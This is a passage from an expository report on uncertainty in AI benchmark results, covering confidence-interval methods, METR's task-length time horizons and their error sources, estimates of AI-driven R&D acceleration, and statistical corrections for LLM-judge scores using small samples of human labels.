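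The formula fails most clearly when a model answers every question correctly. With 20 of 20 correct, p is 1, p(1 − p) is 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This implies that the model could never fail, which 20 correct answers can't establish. When a model gets almost everything right, the interval can extend above 100%.

Simple intervals can also miss the true accuracy too often when scores are less extreme. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies and measured each method's coverage, which is how often its intervals contain the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a similar test with true accuracies from 2% to 98%. The table shows the average coverage of four kinds of 95% interval.

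| Interval | 15 questions | 30 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Basic bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Bayesian (Jeffreys) | 96% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Many of these simulated models scored close to 0 or 100%, where the simple interval is least reliable. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, the simple interval's coverage was 85% with 15 questions and 95% with 100. The simple interval is therefore seriously unreliable for a test with a few dozen questions, but with 100 or more its reliability depends mainly on how close the score is to 0 or 100%.

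### Wilson intervals

The simple interval calculates the standard error from the observed score, which may be far from the true accuracy. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. His interval contains every possible true accuracy θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from θ:

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are

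[p + z²/2n ± (z/2n)√(4np(1 − p) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. This range is sensible because a model with a true accuracy of 84% would still get all 20 right about 3% of the time. For 140 out of 200, the Wilson interval is 63.3% to 75.9%, which is very close to the simple interval.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is a more cautious alternative. It guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true accuracy, but is usually wider than necessary. For a score of 20 out of 20, it runs from 83% to 100%. Someone who must not overstate a test's results may prefer it for the guarantee, despite the extra width.

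### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believes about the model's accuracy before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, under which every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After S correct answers out of n, the updated belief is the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S). The 95% credible interval covers the middle 95% of this distribution, so given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies inside it. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the interval runs from 83.9% to 99.9%.

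The method extends to questions grouped by passage. Bowyer and colleagues assume that the model's accuracy varies between passages, following a beta distribution centred on its overall accuracy. The number of correct answers per passage then follows a beta-binomial distribution. The overall accuracy and the amount of variation between passages are both unknown, so they draw 10,000 pairs of values for them from the prior and weight each pair by how well it fits the results. They then resample the pairs according to those weights and take the middle 95% of the accuracies. In their simulations with grouped questions, this was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. Miller's clustered standard error also gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data.

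A Bayesian calculation can also give the probability that one model is better than another. In the example, the probability that the second model is better is about 81% if the calculation ignores that both models answered the same questions, and about 96% if it uses only their disagreements. The 96% is consistent with the paired 95% interval that just included zero, because that interval leaves out 2.5% on each side and the first model has a 4% chance of being better.

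Bayesian intervals depend on the choice of prior, which is the usual objection to them. The main simulations gave the Bayesian methods an advantage, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior. When they drew accuracies from narrower ranges instead, the Bayesian intervals for a single model were too wide on small samples, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. For most purposes, an interval that is somewhat too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

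### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by simulation instead of with a formula. A computer draws 200 questions at random from the 200 in the benchmark, allowing repeats, and calculates the score on that new set. It does this thousands of times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the scores is the uncertainty interval. The method is popular because it works for almost any kind of score.

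However, the bootstrap can only reuse results that are already in the sample. If a model got all 20 questions right, every resampled set also scores 100%, and the interval again has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that the basic bootstrap's coverage was too low on small samples, and Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 questions. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same weakness but finds that adding a few imaginary results before resampling fixes it. The bootstrap does better on partial-credit scores. In Mitra's test on 50 moderately skewed scores, a version that corrects for skew had 94.3% coverage, compared with 88.7% for a formula similar to the simple one.

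If questions come in groups, the computer has to resample whole groups. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, contains 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling groups instead of single comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider but did not change the ranking of the four models. The effect can be much larger. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated tests of agents that operate a computer, with several runs of each setup and several setups of each scenario. When only the runs were resampled, the intervals contained the true value 17% of the time. Resampling the setups as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the scenarios too raised it to 95%.

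### Choosing a method

The table gives a reasonable choice for common cases.

| Case | Method |
|---|---|
| One model, up to a few hundred independent right-or-wrong questions | Wilson, or Bayesian with a uniform prior |
| One model, thousands of independent questions | Simple interval |
| Questions in many groups | Clustered standard error |
| Questions in only a few groups | Bayesian with a beta-binomial model |
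| Two models, several hundred shared questions or more | Paired standard error |
| Two models, fewer than about 100 shared questions | Bonett–Price |

The Bonett–Price interval makes a small correction to the paired interval by adding one imaginary question to each model's wins. The 14 to 6 split becomes 15 to 7 out of 202, and the interval for the second model's lead becomes −0.6 to 8.5 points. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for small paired comparisons, but Arawjo found that Bonett–Price had better coverage in the worst cases and ran much faster.

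Some scores, such as the F1 score, are not averages of question scores. The F1 score combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. For such scores, Bowyer and colleagues simulate possible values of the underlying rates and calculate the score for each. This method gave much better coverage than the bootstrap on small samples.

Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators might as well use the better methods everywhere, rather than only below some number of questions, because these methods take little extra work and do no worse on large benchmarks. This is good advice for independent questions, but the Wilson interval, like the simple one, doesn't account for grouped questions. In the 200-question example, switching to the Wilson interval moves each end by half a point or less, whereas allowing for the 40 passages moves each end by 3 points.

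## Which uncertainties does an ordinary error bar leave out?

An ordinary error bar covers random variation in which questions the benchmark includes and, if the model attempts each question several times, in its answers. It leaves out the effects of the prompt and the software around the model, errors in any human results used for comparison, the evaluator's choices in analysing the data, and differences between the test and real use. These can matter more than the variation the error bar covers, and adding questions does little to reduce most of them.

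### What more questions can fix

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Do more questions reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | A model solves a task on one attempt and fails on the next | Yes, and so do more attempts |
| Choice of tasks | Another set of tasks would have suited the model better | Yes, especially new kinds of task |
| Prompt and scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools) | The buyer runs the model with different tools | No |
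| Human baseline | The people used for comparison were unusually slow | Only errors that vary from task to task |
| Analysis choices | Two reasonable formulas give different results | Not reliably |
| Step from test to use | Real tasks are less clearly defined than test tasks | No |

A larger test can make an evaluator more confident in a misleading score. Suppose an assistant scores 80% with the evaluator's prompt but would score 75% with the prompt a company uses. With 200 independent questions, the interval is about 74% to 86%, which happens to include the company's result, but with 20,000 it narrows to 79.4% to 80.6% and excludes it. Testing with several prompts would help much more, because the evaluator could see how much the score depends on the prompt.

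### Splitting the variance

A hierarchical model, also called a mixed-effects model, estimates how much of the variation in results comes from each source. Suppose several AI models attempt questions that fall into families, such as questions about the same piece of software. A simple version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + aₘ + b_f + cᵢ.

Here p is the probability that model m succeeds on one attempt at question i in family f. The left side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value, while p must stay between 0 and 1. On the right, μ is the overall level, aₘ is the model's ability, b_f is how easy the family is, and cᵢ is how easy the question is compared with the rest of its family. The last three are each drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the variances of those distributions describe how much models, families and questions differ. Each attempt succeeds at random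 with probability p, which produces the run-to-run variation.

NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. In this equation, benchmark accuracy is the average of p over the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is the average of p over new families and new questions from the same distributions. Suppose μ + aₘ is 1, so the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of typical difficulty, and the combined standard deviation of the family and question terms is 2. The model's generalized accuracy is then about 65%, because hard questions lower its chances by more than easy ones raise them.

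How precisely an evaluator knows each accuracy can differ a great deal. For F families of equal size, with n questions in total and K attempts at each, the squared standard error for generalized accuracy is

SE² = V(families)/F + V(questions)/n + V(runs)/(nK),

where each V is a variance in the scores themselves. Suppose a test has 20 families of ten questions and five attempts at each question, and the three variances are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.10. The standard error is 4.5 percentage points. Doubling the number of questions in the same families reduces it only to 4.2, whereas spreading the original 200 questions over 40 families reduces it to 3.5. For someone who cares only about these exact questions, just the last term counts, and the standard error is 1 point.

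Keller and colleagues recommend this kind of statistical model in their guide for NIST, and use it to estimate the difficulty of individual questions as well as the sources of variance. Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do* reports that their data came from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions and a multilingual test. HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fits hierarchical models with Bayesian methods, which suit tests with few questions.

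The simple equation assumes that the relative difficulty of the questions is the same for every AI model. Evaluators can relax this assumption by adding a term for each combination of AI model and question family, but they then need more data. No equation of this kind can estimate variation that the test doesn't contain. If every run used the same prompt, for example, evaluators can't tell from the results how a different prompt would have changed them.

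### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time, is subject to all six sources of uncertainty in the table. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks. A January 2026 version has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

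METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or has an expert estimate the time if no successful attempt is available. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve,

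p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The two numbers METR estimates for each AI model are h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family. The 80% time horizon follows from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

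In December 2025 METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts, so it accounts for similarity among related tasks and variation between runs. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of scaffold, which METR selects for each model on a separate small set of tasks. A researcher who worked on the original paper wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

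Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because the model's success curve had not fallen far by the longest tasks tested. METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a slope (β) of about 0.6 and a success rate of about 37% on a 30-hour task, and no task was longer than that. The task length at which the model would nearly always fail is therefore a guess based on the shape of the curve.

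### METR's ranking of its errors

In March 2026, METR examined what could make these estimates wrong, after correcting a mistake in its calculation that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to about a quarter. It considered the choice of tasks the most important source of error.

| Source | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Also large |
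| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most models | Usually lower for recent models |
| Errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models (0% to 60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0% to 50%) |

The interval in METR's published results accounts for the choice of tasks but assumes that the curve and the human times are correct. METR found that reasonable alternatives to these assumptions mostly give estimates inside the interval. But most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon, so their effects don't cancel out as random errors would. An interval that allowed for them would probably be wider and centred lower.

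The shape of the curve matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve might give a 99.9% chance of success on a one-minute task. If the model passes only 90% of such tasks, that curve fits the data very badly, and the best fit is a flatter one. The flatter curve also falls more slowly on longer tasks, which raises the 50% horizon. To demonstrate this, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

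METR tried about ten other methods, including some that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. METR also tested how well each method predicted results on a family of tasks left out of the fitting. A logistic curve with the same steepness (β) for every AI model did best, so estimating β separately for each model may add more noise than information.

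A few tasks can also have a large effect on the result. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. METR suspects that the model was very good at this type of work and that these five tasks had too much influence. Leaked answers were another possible explanation, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no memorised answers.

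### How long the tasks take people

METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of 4. These errors don't simply average out, because a task whose recorded time is too high is more likely to end up among the longest tasks. A model that passes those tasks therefore tends to get credit for longer tasks than it completed.

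Nobody can remove the noise from the human times, so METR added more and measured how the horizon changed. If doubling the noise raises a horizon by a third, removing it might lower the horizon by about a quarter. This technique, called SIMEX, suggested that the true horizon for Opus 4.6 was 25% to 40% lower than measured. But adding noise sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon, so the correction is very uncertain.

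METR averages only the successful human attempts at a task, which can make its time horizons too low. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. METR has defended leaving out failed attempts on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting them raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but an error shared by all the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

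The rate of progress is much less sensitive to errors in the human times. If every human time were twice as high as it should be, horizons of 1 and 4 hours would really be 30 minutes and 2 hours, and the second would still be two doublings above the first. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The doubling time would change if the errors grew with the length of the task, for instance because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. METR notes that most of its longer tasks have no human baseline, which makes such an error harder to rule out. The results are therefore more reliable for judging whether AI is improving exponentially than for judging whether a particular model can do a day's work.

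### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Critics object that METR's curve treats tasks of the same length as equally difficult for an AI model, when they clearly aren't. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Resampling tasks puts some of this variation into the interval, but the curve still assumes that, on average, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take.

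Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He used item-response theory, which is related to the hierarchical model above. Exam designers use it to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. For AI, 30-minute tasks were barely harder than 2-minute tasks, but outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

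*How to game the METR plot* makes the more serious objection that the logistic curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. This is partly right. If a suite has about as many tasks that take people 1 to 2 hours as tasks that take 2 to 4, then each extra batch of tasks a model solves roughly doubles its horizon, so a steady rise in the share of tasks solved looks exponential in hours. But the horizon would still have stalled if newer models had stopped solving more tasks. METR's other curves, some of which don't use the logistic formula, gave broadly similar horizons, so using a logarithmic scale for human time probably matters more than the logistic formula.

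METR largely accepts the point about difficulty. It calls human time a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for AI, and says that this and the choice of tasks are its two biggest sources of uncertainty. When it published its March analysis, it had not fitted a model with separate task difficulties for AI, but it thought that doing so was relatively unlikely to move the estimates outside their intervals. Fithian's result doesn't contradict that, because Opus 4.5's interval is so wide that its estimate could change a lot and still fall inside it.

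None of these calculations covers how well test results carry over to real use. METR's human times are for people new to the task, such as a recent hire, and its tasks are self-contained with clear criteria for success. When METR applied the method to using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. When it had maintainers review coding patches, one model's horizon fell from about 50 minutes to 8. Even on suitable tasks, a 50% chance of success is too low for work that is hard to check, and METR thinks some tasks are worth handing to a model only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

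### Why current models are harder to measure

A test can't rank models that pass nearly everything in it. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that the latest models failed relatively few of its tasks, and since May it has labelled any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. In November it published new results, describing capabilities in the title as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research.

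The update adds longer tasks to address this, but each one needs a human baseline, and timing three people on a single 100-hour task takes 300 hours of skilled work. Evaluators can use an expert's estimate instead, but estimates are less reliable than measured times, and the long tasks that would rely on them are the ones needed to measure the best models.

Success on long, open-ended work is also harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by letting a program check its answers, but they can't easily do that for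 choosing a research direction. A long horizon on checkable tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model would do the rest of a researcher's job. Adding tasks that require judgment tests a wider range of abilities, but it makes the result depend on who grades them.

Assessments of the newest models rely on less data of the traditional kind. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, based mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. Running that task a hundred times would measure run-to-run variation precisely, but not how much the result depends on the task, because the differences between task families in the hierarchical equation can't be estimated from a single family.

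### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the broader question of whether AI is speeding up AI development. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The public part relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast scores have risen since October 2025 with their rate of increase between March 2024 and October 2025. For example, a change from 10 points a year to 19 would be an acceleration of 1.9 times.

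Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of about two, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that progress had hardly accelerated, yet it lies well outside the interval, because the interval is calculated on the assumption that the main analysis is the right one.

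Some of the difference comes from which AI models are included. With models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including newer internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

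Comparing growth rates also assumes that gaining a point at the top of the index takes as much progress as gaining one lower down. Fithian showed that equal steps in METR's horizons don't represent equal steps in difficulty. An index built from benchmarks could have the same fault, which a larger set of questions would not reveal.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress at twice its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The benchmark estimate alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, since 1.9 is just below it and both the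 interval and the range of alternative analyses extend well above and below it.

### Reporting a range of analyses

A single interval can't describe this evidence fairly. It is clearer to report each kind of uncertainty separately.

| Result | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Main analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
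| Range of estimates across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 depends on which alternative analyses the researchers tried, so it is not a confidence interval. Including one strange analysis could widen it, and choosing the alternatives cautiously could narrow it. The share of analyses with estimates above 2 is not the probability that the true figure is above 2, because ten of the analyses might differ only in a trivial detail. The range also leaves out the sampling error in each estimate.

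An evaluator can make such a range more informative by choosing the main analysis before seeing the results, listing the alternatives, and identifying the choice that changes the answer most. Readers can then decide whether they find that choice reasonable. A reader who thinks other companies' models belong in the comparison should start from 1.4, and one who disagrees should start from 1.9. Neither has reason to believe the average of the two figures.

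METR's overall judgment should be reported on a separate line because it draws on evidence beyond the benchmarks, including interviews and internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Outsiders can examine the public case for the 1.9, but they have to rely on METR's account of how much the redacted evidence supports it.

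## How can a few real outcomes correct many cheap scores?

An evaluator can score thousands of answers with an automated judge, pay people to check a small sample of them, and use the judge's errors in that sample to correct the overall score. The corrected score estimates what people would have said about all the answers. The same approach works for results that are harder to obtain, such as whether a patch is still in use a year later, but the corrected score estimates only what the evaluator measured in the sample. If maintainers reviewed the sampled patches, it estimates how many patches maintainers would accept, not how many will cause trouble later.

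### A judge with known error rates

Suppose a judge marks each answer right or wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the judge passes a share p of its answers:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the correct answers that the judge passes, and the second is the wrong answers it lets through. Solving for θ gives

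θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and passes 70% of answers. The true accuracy is then 0.50/0.75, or 66.7%. To check, take 300 answers, of which 200 are correct. The judge passes 190 of the correct answers and 20 of the 100 wrong ones, which makes 210, or 70%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from imperfect test results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. They point out that a judge's raw score can be too high or too low. The judge in the example overrates models with a true accuracy below 80% and underrates those above it. It also shrinks the differences between models. Its pass rate rises only from 20% to 95% as true accuracy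 rises from 0 to 100%, so a true lead of 10 points looks like 7.5.

### The error rates are estimates too

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected score. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

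Here n is the number of answers that only the judge has scored, q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ is the specificity, m₁ is the number of labelled answers that people found correct, and m₀ is the number they found wrong.

Suppose the judge scores 2,000 answers and people label another 200, of which 133 are correct and 67 are wrong. The standard error of the corrected accuracy is 3.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 61% to 73%. Treating the judge's error rates as exact would narrow the interval to 64% to 69%. Using the judge's uncorrected score would give 68% to 72%, which excludes the true accuracy. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the error rates, so scoring a million more answers with the judge would reduce the standard error only to 2.7 points.

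In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, Lee and colleagues' interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except at the few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

People who can label 200 answers could simply report the average of those labels. In the example, the standard error would be 3.3 points, so the 2,000 judged answers add very little. If a judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, the formula in Lee and colleagues' paper implies that it must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat the labels alone. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

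*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on measuring the uncertainty of generated text. Of the 61 that used an automated judge, only 14 compared it with human judgments. Ilia and Aziz then used human labels to rank seven measures of a model's confidence by how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. When a poor judge supplied the labels instead, the measure that had ranked first often dropped to between fourth and sixth place.

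### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula needs a judge that gives right-or-wrong verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that works with any kind of cheap score, including ratings and predicted probabilities. It averages the cheap scores, then adds the average error found on the labelled cases:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)).

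The first sum covers the N cases that have only a cheap score f. The second covers the n labelled cases, where y is the true result. If the labelled cases are a random sample, the estimate is right on average however inaccurate the scores are, because the second term cancels their bias.

Suppose the judge again passes 70% of 2,000 answers. In a random sample of 200 other answers, the judge passes 144 (72%) and people accept 138 (69%). The judge overstates accuracy by 3 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 3 = 67%. The human labels alone would give 69%. The corrected estimate is lower because the judge passed a larger share of the sample than of the 2,000, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier.

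The variance has one part for each sum:

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

With thousands of judge scores, the first part is small, so precision depends mainly on how much the judge's errors vary from case to case. A judge that scores every essay exactly 10 points too high would be as useful as a perfect one. In the example, the judge and the people disagree on 20 of the 200 answers, so Var(y − f) is about 0.099. The standard error is √(0.21/2000 + 0.099/200), or 2.4 points, compared with 3.3 points using the labels alone.

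### When cheap scores make the estimate worse

A poor judge adds more noise than information. If it were right only 60% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, the standard error would be 4.5 points, and the evaluator would do better to ignore it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the cheap scores an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (average score on unlabelled cases − average score on labelled cases).

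Setting λ to 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value is Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)], which the evaluator estimates from the data. The table compares the methods for the two judges, with 200 randomly chosen labels, 2,000 other judged answers and a true accuracy of 66.7%.

| Method | Standard error with the good judge (95% and 80%) | Standard error with the poor judge (60% and 60%) |
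|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Correction formula | 3.1 points | 18 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 2.4 points | 4.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |

The correction formula does so badly with the poor judge because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is only 0.2, so it multiplies every error by five. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples and an imperfect judge, the correction formula always has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference. It also proves that with right-or-wrong scores, no standard method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best λ.

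With the best λ and many cheap scores, the share of labels saved is about ρ², the square of the correlation between the cheap scores and the labels. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of the labels, and one of 0.5 saves 25%. The good judge in the table has a correlation of 0.77, so it could save about 60%.

How often a judge agrees with people is a poor guide to how much it reduces the number of human labels needed. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that marks every answer correct agrees with people on 95% of answers. But its scores have no correlation with the human labels, so just as many labels are needed as without it.

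### Tests on translations and chatbots

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six sets of machine translations that people had scored in full, so the true difference between any two systems was known. They repeatedly hid all but 20 to 200 of the human scores and added automated scores for 800 more passages. The 95% intervals computed only from the scores of GEMBA, a judge based on a language model, were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals computed from the human scores alone.

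The size of the gain depended on the scoring method. MetricX, a trained scoring model, narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU, an older measure of word overlap. Having both systems translate the same passages also helped, since using different passages for each system increased the variance of the prediction-powered estimates by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

Gao and colleagues also found that the usual significance test can produce too many false positives when there are few labels. In simulations with no real difference between systems, it detected one more than 5% of the time. They suggest a permutation test, which randomly flips which system counts as the better one and checks how often a difference as large as the observed one appears. This test detected fewer real differences but was more reliable with small samples.

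Chen and colleagues got less encouraging results on Chatbot Arena. In three comparisons between models, they used labels for 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 labels per comparison. The 90% intervals had an average width of 27 to 30 points with the best λ, 35 to 44 with λ = 1, and 76 to 96 with the correction formula. But the labels alone, without any judge, would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted people's votes so poorly that there was almost nothing to gain from using them.

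### Judging a model better than the judge

Evaluators most want cheap scores for new models, but a new model may be better than any available judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a right-or-wrong judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. In the paper's experiments, larger savings were rare and appeared only when the best models judged much weaker ones.

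They also show how a weaker judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of true-or-false questions correctly and grades other models by whether their answers match its own. Model A correctly answers those questions and another 5% of the set, for a true accuracy of 85%. Model B correctly answers those questions and another 15% of the set, for 95%. The judge marks a model wrong whenever it correctly answers a question the judge missed, so A scores 95% and B scores 85%. Evaluators could detect the problem with a random sample of human labels, but they would need nearly as many labels as they would without the judge.

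Halving the labeling work is still worthwhile when each label takes an expert several hours. But people usually expect automated judges to eliminate almost all human grading, which would save much more time.

### Outcomes that arrive years later

Some outcomes arrive too late for evaluators to label even a small sample. A company that starts a trial of a coding assistant today can't check any of the code for defects that appear after a year, but it can measure early results, such as reviewers' decisions and the first month's bug reports. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and other economists developed the surrogate index, which combines several early measurements, called surrogates, to predict the late outcome.

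The company first takes older records that contain both the surrogates S and the late outcome Y, and uses them to estimate h(S), the average outcome for cases with those surrogates. It then runs a randomized trial, measures S in both groups, and estimates the effect of the assistant as

average h(S) with the assistant − average h(S) without it.

This requires the old relationship between S and Y to hold in the trial. The main assumption is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates. Two changes with the same surrogate values must therefore have the same expected number of defects, whether or not the assistant helped write them. This assumption is more plausible with many surrogates than with only one, such as the number of tumours found, which cancer screening trials often rely on.

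A coding assistant could easily break the assumption. Suppose that in the old records, changes that reviewers approved immediately averaged 0.2 defects over the following year, and other changes averaged 0.5. In the trial, reviewers immediately approve 60% of changes made without the assistant and 70% of those made with it. The index predicts 0.32 defects per change without the assistant and 0.29 with it, a 9% reduction.

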